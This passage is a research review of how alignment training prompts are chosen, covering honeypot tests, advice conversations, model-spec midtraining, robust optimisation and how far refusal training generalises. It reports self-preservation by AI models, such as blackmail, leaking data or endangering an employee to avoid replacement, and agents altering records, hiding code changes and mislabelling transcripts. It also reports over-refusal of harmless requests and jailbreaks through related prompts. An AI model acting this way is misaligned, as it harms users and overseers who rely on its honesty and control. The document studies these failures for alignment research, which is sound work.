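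The researchers then kept this kind of prompt but improved the responses by adding an instruction during generation to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, such as the point that changing performance data would falsify records. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

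In the last dataset, the advice prompts from Anthropic's layered pipeline, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In the power-grid example, Claude declines to name a new threshold because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should be involved in the decision. It suggests immediate automation only for defensive measures that are easy to reverse.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
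|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, responses that reason about ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot sets. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

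Training on prompts unlike the test scenarios has a second advantage, even if they teach no better than similar ones. After a model has trained on scenarios that resemble a test, a good score may reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario. Training on advice prompts instead means honeypots can still test whether good conduct carries over to different situations.

### What the comparison leaves open

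The experiment changed both the prompts and the responses, so the advice prompts may be better training material, or Claude may have written better responses to them. For the honeypots, the researchers added a short instruction and filtered the results. For the advice prompts, Claude also rewrote each response while referring to the relevant section of the constitution, which it did not do for the honeypots. Leaving out that step undid most of the improvement.

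The advice set was 28 times as efficient in tokens, using 3 million where the large honeypot set used 85 million. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, while the one advice conversation that Kutasov and colleagues print in full has roughly 1,100. If that conversation is typical, the advice set had about a tenth as many prompts, which is still a large saving, but much of the 28-fold difference would be due to shorter transcripts. Both rates were also near 1%, so the tests can't show which dataset worked better.

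How much the advice prompts differ from the target situations is also debatable. They contain no tools and the assistant takes no action, so the format is very different. But the pipeline that produced them began with a summary of the behaviour the developers wanted to remove, and many of the dilemmas concern oversight. The experiment shows that training a model on giving advice can change how it acts when the principle is nearly the same. It provides much less evidence about whether training on advice about, say, a copyright dispute would prevent blackmail.

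There is some evidence from a second laboratory. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice conversations written to bring out a list of desirable traits. The researchers then tested it on four kinds of situation that differed from the training data:

- a user with delusions who tries to get the model to confirm them over many turns
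- a task with tools and strong pressure to break a constraint
- an email agent facing a conflict over its goals or a threat to its autonomy
- an auditor model that adapts its pressure over five turns

The researchers describe the improvements as mild to significant and found some on every test. This supports the claim that training on advice can affect how a model behaves when it uses tools. They didn't compare advice with prompts closer to the target situations, so the results don't show that advice works better.

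Their work also exposed a problem with prompts designed to bring out a principle. An early dataset taught the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the prompt was "What is 1+1?". If every prompt calls for a trait, the model can learn to always show it, because nothing in the data penalises doing so. Google DeepMind found that mixing in ordinary training data helped a lot with the problems such narrow prompts cause.

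### Identical prompts, different values

What a model learns from a prompt also depends on its earlier training data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, a written description of how it should behave and why.

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One Llama 3.1 8B model trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and another trained on documents that attributed them to loyalty to America. Both were then fine-tuned on identical conversations about cheese, so any difference between them came from the documents. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

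There are two ways this could happen. The documents might change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, or they might simply make it more pro-American on their own. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these by measuring an interaction:

I = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. If the two kinds of training merely add up, I is zero. A positive value means that the documents and the conversations have more effect together than their separate effects would predict.

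In their reproduction, Baines and colleagues tested six models on both values. Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the strongest effect for America (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. The researchers used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the original data, but their results suggest that documents don't reliably determine what a model learns from ambiguous prompts.

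The results for agents are stronger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on single-turn conversations without tools. In the tests, the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

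| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models already trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. On Qwen3, however, training on enough conversations with written reasoning nearly eliminated the difference. The documents therefore seem most useful when a developer has few good prompts.

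Kutasov and colleagues had some success with documents even without matching conversations. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by generic chats. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

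OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose the aligned action, and another on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned one. After reasoning training, the two models scored about the same on most chat tests, and neither differed significantly from an untreated model on agentic tests overall. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This omission may explain part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues, who found that documents worked much better when combined with demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's documents helped when only generic chats followed. The documents' content also differed, and no experiment has tried both collections on the same model.

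### Do the reasons matter?

Teaching principles could work because the model learns the reasons behind them, or just because it sees more text about good conduct. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the explanations in length. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations did better on one problem, in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

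Khursheed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and found little difference between the trained models on tests of misalignment and honesty. They used three constitutions. The first gave no reason for its rules, the second justified the rules on the grounds that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. But the third constitution's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason does little to explain why harm is wrong or how to recognise it in a new case, so the experiment is a poor test of whether good explanations help.

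### Sixty-six statements about personality

An extreme version of the view would train on prompts that never mention harm. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". For each, the model had to answer that it did not agree. Their method, Latent Personality Alignment, adds worst-case disturbances to the model's internal representations, as Hu and colleagues did. It trains the model's parameters θ to solve

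min_θ Σₓ max_‖δ‖≤ε L_θ(h(x) + δ, y),

where h(x) is the internal representation of statement x, δ is a disturbance of limited size ε, y is the correct answer, and L is large when the model gives that answer a low probability.

On Qwen3 8B, this reduced the success of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero. The usual version of the method needs 4,947 harmful prompts, 75 times as many examples. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% under the usual version. Mistral 7B, which started with less safety training, went from complying with 79% of direct harmful requests to 33%, so it still complied with a third of them. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

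The ablations make it less clear that these results support distant prompts. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on irrelevant traits, on randomly shuffled answers, and on reversed answers, so that the model had to agree that it insults people. All of these could reduce the success rate of direct requests to 5% or less, but with a severe loss of general ability. Good character was evidently not necessary for resisting attacks. The choice of statements affected how much ability the model kept, and a model that has lost much of its ability may fail to give harmful answers for that reason alone. Every variant also used the internal disturbances, so the experiment can't show what the 66 prompts would achieve with ordinary fine-tuning.

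### Talk and conduct

Training on prompts unlike the target situations may teach a model to talk well about ethics without changing what it does. This objection seems to apply especially to advice prompts, which only require the model to talk.

The agentic tests are suitable evidence here because they score actions, such as sending a threatening email. In the published example of blackmail, the model called its plan an "ethical gray area" and went ahead with it. After training on advice, a model in the same scenario considered five options, rejected blackmail as coercion, and accepted the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it. Kutasov and colleagues chose these examples, but the fall in the average rate shows that behavior changed as well as language.

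Other experiments show that models can describe the desired behavior without reliably following it. Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could recall the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Khursheed and colleagues trained three models that could cite their constitution when explaining their choices. None did better than the original model on a test of agentic misalignment, and two did somewhat worse.

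The clearest separation comes from an invented task in which Baines and colleagues had models assign crews to trading runs. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%. In chat, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

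Baines and colleagues found the same fragility, in a milder form, when they repeated the Qwen2.5 experiment on self-preservation. With 2% of the training responses reversed, the misalignment rate of the model trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%. The rate without the documents was 65%, so the documents still gave considerable protection. A developer who relies on principles therefore has to check the rest of the training data for prompts that reward the opposite behavior.

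Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow clauses of the charter that fine-tuning had never demonstrated. With documents about the whole charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. A defender of principles can fairly object that the charter consists largely of eligibility tests and tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the crew that has waited longest, which a model can't work out from a general reason. It might, however, work out that blackmail is wrong from what it has learned about coercion.

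Good results on the honeypot tests also leave much of the models' behaviour untested, even if the models did not recognise that they were being tested. After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic searched more broadly through simulated deployments and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy.

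## Average failures or worst failures: one budget under different designs

Two developers can agree on every fact about a model and still choose different prompts because they have different goals. Matching the prompts to real use lowers the average failure rate, in which a rare situation counts for little. Spreading prompts evenly, or giving every stratum a minimum quota, makes it less likely that any one situation goes very badly. An invented example shows how much these goals can conflict.

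A developer has 10,000 training prompts to divide among three strata: ordinary questions (90% of use), sensitive personal conversations (9%) and tasks with tools (1%). After training on n prompts from a stratum, the model has a failure rate of a/n there, where a measures how hard the stratum is to learn. The value of a is 10 for ordinary questions, 40 for sensitive conversations and 90 for tool tasks. The table lists the strata in that order.

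| How the developer divides the prompts | Prompts | Failure rates | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | 9,000 / 900 / 100 | 0.1% / 4.4% / 90% | 1.4% |
| To minimise the average | 5,132 / 3,245 / 1,623 | 0.2% / 1.2% / 5.5% | 0.34% |
| Equally | 3,333 each | 0.3% / 1.2% / 2.7% | 0.41% |
| To equalise failure rates | 714 / 2,857 / 6,429 | 1.4% each | 1.4% |

The second row sets training quotas by the rule that follows from the model of Rolf and colleagues. For the curve a/n, the rule makes n proportional to √(W · a), where W is a stratum's share of use. Neyman allocation would give different quotas, because it minimises the error in measuring failures.

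Sampling by share is a poor choice here for either goal, since equal quotas give a lower average failure rate and a far lower worst rate. The other three designs trade off the average against the worst rate. Compared with the design that has the best average, equal quotas add only 0.06 percentage points to the average and halve the failure rate on tool tasks. Equalising the failure rates nearly halves the tool-task rate again, but it more than triples the average because ordinary questions then get only 714 prompts.

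### What each division implies about harm

A developer who picks one of these rows also makes a judgement about harm, perhaps without noticing. If a failure in a stratum does harm c, the quotas that minimise total harm are proportional to √(W · a · c), so we can use the quotas to calculate the harms that would justify them.

Equal quotas are best if a failure on a tool task is 10 times as bad as one on an ordinary question and a failure in a sensitive conversation is 2.5 times as bad. Equal failure rates are best only if the tool failure is 810 times as bad and the sensitive-conversation failure is 40 times as bad. Sampling by share is best if a failure on a tool task is 1/810 as bad as one on an ordinary question, which is hard to defend when the tools can send emails or move money.

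Adversarial sampling can serve either goal, depending on whether it takes frequency into account. If the developer keeps adding prompts in proportion to p(x) · f(x), strata with high failure rates catch up until the totals approach √(W · a), the division that minimises the average. If the developer ignores frequency and adds prompts in proportion to f(x) alone, the totals approach 1,667, 3,333 and 5,000, with a worst failure rate of 1.8% and an average of 0.67%. A ranking by hardness like Gupta and colleagues' weights prompts in roughly this way. Always adding to the stratum with the highest failure rate leads to the last row of the table.

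### When the worst case is the right target

It might seem that fear of a single disaster favours minimising the worst failure rate, but the argument is less direct than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The largest such probability among n prompts is the worst-query risk. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour:

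1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i.

If users' prompts are independent draws from the target distribution, the chance that a behaviour appears at least once in responses to n prompts is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ, which depends only on n and the behaviour's average rate, R. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but is almost certain to appear among a million. A developer who fears even one disaster therefore has reason to lower the average rate of disastrous failures, and to estimate that rate from more than a count of failures in a small test. Jones and colleagues estimated the risk by extrapolating from the prompts most likely to elicit the behaviour. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

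A better argument for designing for the worst case is that attackers choose their prompts, so they can send every one from the stratum where the model is weakest, whatever its share of ordinary use. Another is that use can change. In the example, if slightly more than 2% of use moves from ordinary questions to tool tasks, equal quotas give a lower average failure rate than the division that was best before the move. If 5% moves, the average is 0.53% with equal quotas and 0.61% with the earlier division.

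Distributionally robust optimisation makes this concern precise. It minimises

max Σₓ p′(x) · f(x),

where the maximum is over all prompt distributions p′ within some distance ρ of the training distribution. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary average over training prompts. As ρ grows, it approaches the failure rate on the worst prompts. One common distance is total variation, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

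### Reweighting towards badly served cases

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this idea to shifts in prompts. At each training step, the algorithm computes the model's loss on each example in a small batch, moves up to a fraction ρ of the total weight onto the examples with the highest losses, and updates the model with those weights. The paper uses this method for reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO.

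The reward models started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and were trained on 400,000 comparisons. They were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| ρ | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
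| 0.4 | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best setting improved the average by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved more clearly, but safety did not improve. At ρ = 1, the algorithm can put all the weight on the single worst example in each batch, and the resulting reward models were no better than guessing. On two further tests of trained assistants, the best settings gained between one and three points. The best ρ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, so a developer would have trouble choosing it in advance.

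Sahu and Wells (2026) report larger gains in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. One version of their method weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the worst cases. They trained two Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on human preference pairs from another source. A model won a pair if training had made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. With the smaller model, their best version won 77.3% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for the same method without robustness. With the larger model, the figures were 78.0% and 75.0%.

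The paper's main theoretical result is that robustness doesn't necessarily require more data. For a simplified model with d parameters and n examples, the squared parameter error shrinks in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does in ordinary training. But the paper is mostly about shifts in what people prefer, so it gives only limited evidence about new kinds of prompts. The test also compares the probabilities of existing responses, and a model could do well on it without behaving better in conversation.

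A worst-case objective can also waste prompts on a stratum that no amount of data will fix. Suppose 2% of tool tasks in the example are impossible to get right, so their failure rate is 2% + 90/n. Equalising the failure rates now takes about 8,370 tool-task prompts and leaves every stratum at 3.1%.

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) avoids this by first training a specialist model on each dataset. It then trains one general model on all of them, drawing more examples from the datasets where the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's by the most. A hard dataset gets no extra examples if the specialist does equally badly on it. In the example, equalising only the avoidable failures would leave tool tasks at 3.4% and bring the other strata down to 1.4%. In experiments that combined helpfulness, harmlessness and coding, the method improved average performance by up to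 9.42% over ordinary mixing, so focusing on the datasets where the model is furthest behind the specialist can also improve the average.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) criticises earlier robust methods for being too conservative or needing extra computation. One way to limit the computation is to keep the total amount of sampling fixed, as *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does by sampling fewer responses to easy prompts and more to hard ones. That method is for reasoning tasks, but the budget in alignment training also covers both prompts and responses.

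### A stratum missing from the taxonomy

Suppose that a further 0.5% of use is agents negotiating with other agents, that the taxonomy omits this use, and that the model fails 60% of the time there. All four divisions in the first table give this stratum no prompts. It adds about 0.3 points to the average, raising the best average failure rate from 0.34% to 0.64%. That increase is nearly five times the difference between equal quotas and the best average. Robust training doesn't help either, because the algorithms can only reweight examples they already have.

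The developer could find the missing stratum by spreading some prompts evenly. If the developer sets aside 500 prompts and spreads them over 100 equal regions, one of which is negotiation between agents, about five will be in that region. The chance that the model fails at least one of them is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Although five prompts would teach the model little, a failure would show the developer which region to investigate. Taking 500 prompts from the other strata raises their average failure rate only from 0.34% to 0.36%.

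A search for failures could also find the new stratum, negotiations. Only 50 of 10,000 recent conversations are negotiations, but they would account for about 30 of the model's roughly 64 failures. If negotiations are as hard as tool tasks, the split of the next 10,000 prompts that minimises the average failure rate would give them about 1,030. Their failure rate would then fall to 8.7% and the overall average to 0.42%.

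Both methods can still miss it, for instance if the measured space doesn't separate negotiations from ordinary chat, or if the product that allows negotiations hasn't been released.

### Where the learning curve breaks

The curve a/n is convenient but optimistic. It falls towards zero as the number of prompts grows, although wrong scores or impossible tasks may keep the real failure rate higher. It also gives failure rates above 100% when there are very few prompts, so it can't describe the start of training.

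The example also assumes that doubling the prompts halves the failure rate, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. When Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five datasets of images, book reviews and personal records, the exponent on a group's own examples ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many prompts with an exponent of 0.5, and 32 times as many with an exponent of 0.2.

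The conclusions change if we rerun the example with an exponent of 0.5 and the same failure rates at 1,000 prompts. The lowest possible average failure rate is now 0.66%, compared with 0.74% for equal quotas and 0.96% for sampling by share, so departing from the shares still helps, but much less than before. Equalising failure rates now takes 8,265 prompts for tool tasks and leaves the failure rate at 3.1% everywhere, far above the averages for the other designs.

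Developers could estimate the curves from a small trial, but the estimates may be unstable. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted the curves, and calculated how to divide a new set of 40,000 reviews to minimise the higher of the two error rates. Over ten trials, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. But the average error on their datasets changed little over a wide middle range of divisions, so a rough quota may be good enough if the average is the goal.

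Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that prompts from one stratum have no effect on the others. An extra prompt can worsen the model's behavior on another stratum, as happens with over-refusal, or improve it, in which case leaving a stratum out may do little damage.

### How much one kind of example covers another

A study of activation probes measures this second effect. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for example to detect harmful replies while the model is in use. Training a probe does not change the model.

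In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training sets, which ranged from 10 to 590 conversations. Each of the fourteen test sets represented a different kind of conversation, such as doctor–patient dialogues or unjustified refusals. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, and three smaller models gave the same broad pattern.

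The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. When the generators received descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the test, the high-stakes probes improved little beyond 110–170 conversations, and the harmfulness probes improved little beyond 110–350. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

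The concepts differed much more in how well one kind of training example substituted for another than in how quickly a probe learned them. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test, a probe typically made half of its eventual improvement within 7 to 11 examples, whatever the concept. These results suggest that the difference for instruction-following isn't explained by its being harder to learn.

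| Concept | AUROC on other kinds after training on one kind | Improvement kept when the tested kind is left out |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 67% |

Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this lack of substitution, or 66% when the training examples came from existing datasets. The invented budget assumes no substitution, so instruction-following resembles it most. A stratum missing from the taxonomy would have mattered little for high-stakes situations.

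The study also tested adversarial sampling. Attacker models wrote conversations that probes initially trained on 50 conversations might misclassify, and a judge model supplied the correct labels. After ten rounds of retraining on the successful attacks, AUROC had risen by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes did better than the best ones trained on ordinary synthetic conversations.

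Those gains came when the attackers had descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the test. When they knew only the concept, the gain for instruction-following was about 0.04. For that concept, the search worked much better with a good taxonomy than without one.

These results are only indirect evidence about alignment training, which has to change what a model does, not just find a distinction it already represents. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a few hundred examples may be enough to train a probe but far too few to make conduct reliable. The results also cover only three concepts, so it is unclear which kinds of conduct would resemble instruction-following. A developer could apply the same test to trained behaviour by fine-tuning a model on one stratum at a time and measuring failures on all the others. The largest quotas would then go to strata that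 improve only with their own prompts.

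## How far behaviour carries from trained prompts to new ones

The five views disagree mainly about how far training on one prompt changes behaviour on others. If it affects only very similar prompts, a developer needs a training prompt similar to every situation that matters. If good conduct generalises to very different prompts, a few well-chosen prompts are enough, and the developer can spend the rest of the budget on better responses.

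### A ball around each training prompt

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models short-range transfer. In this account, prompts are points in a space, and each training prompt protects every prompt within a distance ε of it. The trained model fails on all other prompts.

An evaluator sends test prompts in rounds. After each round, a trainer adds that round's prompts to the training set and can also transform stored prompts into new ones, as a developer might paraphrase old examples. The trainer tries to cover all the evaluator's prompts in as few rounds as possible.

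The simplest example uses a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has five prompts, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and sends them in that order. The trainer can shift stored prompts by 1/3 or 2/3 of the circle. In fifteenths, the evaluator's prompts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the shifts are 5 and 10. No shift moves one of these prompts exactly onto another, but a shifted prompt can land only 1/15 away from one.

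If ε is no more than 1/15, the shifts are useless and the trainer has to wait for all five prompts to arrive. If ε is 0.08, slightly above the threshold, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Evaluator sends | Trainer adds | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/5, and both stored prompts shifted by 2/3 (to 2/3 and 13/15) | 1/5, 3/5, 4/5 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

With p evaluator prompts and shifts in steps of 1/q, the threshold is gcd(p, q)/(pq), where gcd is the greatest common divisor, so small changes in p can matter a lot. If the evaluator has six prompts instead of five, shifts of 1/3 land exactly on other evaluator prompts. A trainer who can apply every shift in each round then covers all six in two rounds, however small ε is. With five prompts and ε below the threshold, the same trainer needs five rounds. For synthetic data, variations help only if they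 resemble the ways future prompts will differ, so paraphrasing every stored chat does little for prompts that differ by including tools.

### The cost of a short reach

A circle has only one dimension, and the number of training prompts needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a cube with sides of length 1 is divided into cells with sides of 0.2, with a training prompt at the centre of each, every possible prompt is within 0.1 of a training prompt along each dimension. This takes 5ᵈ prompts in d dimensions. If behaviour carries from each training prompt throughout a cell with sides of 0.5, only 2ᵈ are needed.

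| Dimensions | Cells with sides of 0.2 | Cells with sides of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,024 |

At the shorter reach, 10,000 prompts are enough to cover five dimensions but not six. In ten dimensions, making the reach 2.5 times longer cuts the number of prompts needed by a factor of more than 9,000. A modest disagreement about reach therefore leads to very different advice about how many prompts to write.

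The covering number of a space is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that covers it. With ordinary straight-line distance, covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 0.1, because each ball fills so little of the cube.

These figures are too pessimistic for real prompts, which fill only a small part of an embedding space. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the points vary, is a better guide than the number of coordinates in each vector. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports that large vision and language models whose embeddings had a lower intrinsic dimension did better on test data. This correlation across models is consistent with the arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how far safety training carries to new prompts. A developer also doesn't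 need to cover the whole space if most of the target distribution lies in a small part of it.

### An experiment with 47 training prompts

Wang and colleagues tested whether refusal training mainly affects prompts close to the trained ones. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 47 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, repeating each about 34 times. They sampled ten answers to each of 2,999 other requests from the same dataset and used a judge model to identify refusals. They also measured the distance from each test prompt to the nearest training prompt in the original model's embedding space.

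The last two columns below show the levels at which refusal flattened out near the training prompts and far from them. These levels come from curves fitted to the results, using the distance measure most strongly related to refusal.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | After, near | After, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
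| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

Refusal clearly declined with distance in all three models, but gradually. On a scale where 1 is the distance of the farthest test prompt, Llama's refusal rate began to fall at 0.04 and levelled off only at 0.47. A ball with a sharp edge is therefore a rough approximation.

Mistral also showed a good deal of transfer to distant prompts. After training, it refused 57% of the most distant prompts, compared with 12% of all test prompts before training. Llama and Qwen refused the most distant prompts slightly less often than they had refused test prompts overall before training, so they may have gained nothing there. This comparison is imprecise because the original refusal rates may also have varied with distance.

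The averages after training overstate how well the behaviour carries to new prompts, because only 384 of the test prompts were a random sample. The researchers chose the rest for being close to training prompts under some measure.

 

The results also depend on the choice of measure. When Wang and colleagues represented each prompt by the average of its final-layer vectors, Llama's near and far levels were 93% and 52%, instead of 100% and 22%.

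The models did not start refusing everything. Accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most two percentage points, a measure of fluency changed by less than 5%, and no model refused more than one of 30 plain harmless requests. The refusal check is weak, because a model that refused 10% of such requests would still pass it about 18% of the time, and because it left out harmless requests that look like attacks, where Gupta and colleagues found over-refusal is worst.

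The training also changed only a small add-on to each model, and repeating 47 prompts many times may encourage memorisation more than using thousands of varied ones would. Even the most distant test prompts were disguised harmful requests in a chat, so the experiment can't show how far the trained behaviour carries over to agents.

### Failures close to refused prompts

Larger models can also fail on prompts close to ones they refuse. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) started from 100 harmful requests that GPT-4o refused. For each request, they generated about 1,000 natural-sounding questions related in meaning, without asking for questions that would get past safety training. For 89 of the 100 requests, at least one related question drew a harmful answer.

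On average, only 36 of the 1,000 questions succeeded, so the failure to generalise is less complete than it sounds. If successes were independent, a success rate of 0.22% per question would be enough to produce at least one success for 89% of requests. The result is alarming if attackers can keep trying, but fairly reassuring about the average question. In a later talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) concluded that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely".

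Distance also mattered in tests on the older GPT-3.5, where attacks succeeded less often as the questions became more similar to the original request. However, Addepalli and colleagues could only guess that the original requests had been in the newer models' training data, so they measured distance from a prompt the model refused, which may not be one it was trained on.

Rewording a published safety test can change how a model behaves, even when the meaning stays the same. In 2026, researchers rewrote a published insider trading scenario in 200 ways that kept its meaning, and ran each version 100 times on a range of models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Llama 3.3 helped with the illegal trade more than 85% of the time with the published wording, but only 1% of the time with shorter versions. Qwen 3 helped 0% of the time with much shorter versions and about 30% of the time with versions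 slightly shorter than the original.

The ball model would predict the opposite result if these models had trained on the published scenario with good responses. They may instead have trained on the scenario alongside accounts of a model making the trade, and learned to continue the story the same way. Nobody has established this, and the scenario's creators had marked their data to keep it out of training sets. Length may also be part of the cause, since rewritten versions of about the original length also failed more often.

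### Is it the size of the model?

The evidence for local transfer seems at odds with Anthropic's finding that training on advice conversations changed how Claude acted as an agent. Model size may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used much smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

But small models can also generalise a long way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about a single subject, such as cars or careers. A judge model rated more than 95% of the original model's answers to 44 test questions as aligned, but after fine-tuning, more than 40% were misaligned. The model trained on career advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and less often to questions about its worldview and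 everyday relationships. Good conduct may not spread as easily as bad conduct did here.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) offers some evidence that size matters for good conduct. Singh trained models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and rewarded moral reasoning. Singh tested the models on 30 stories about topics like corruption and whistleblowing, with added instructions that pushed them to adopt a less ethical persona. Each choice was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less ethical choices.

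| Model | Increase under pressure, untrained | Increase under pressure, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.162 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.180 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.027 |

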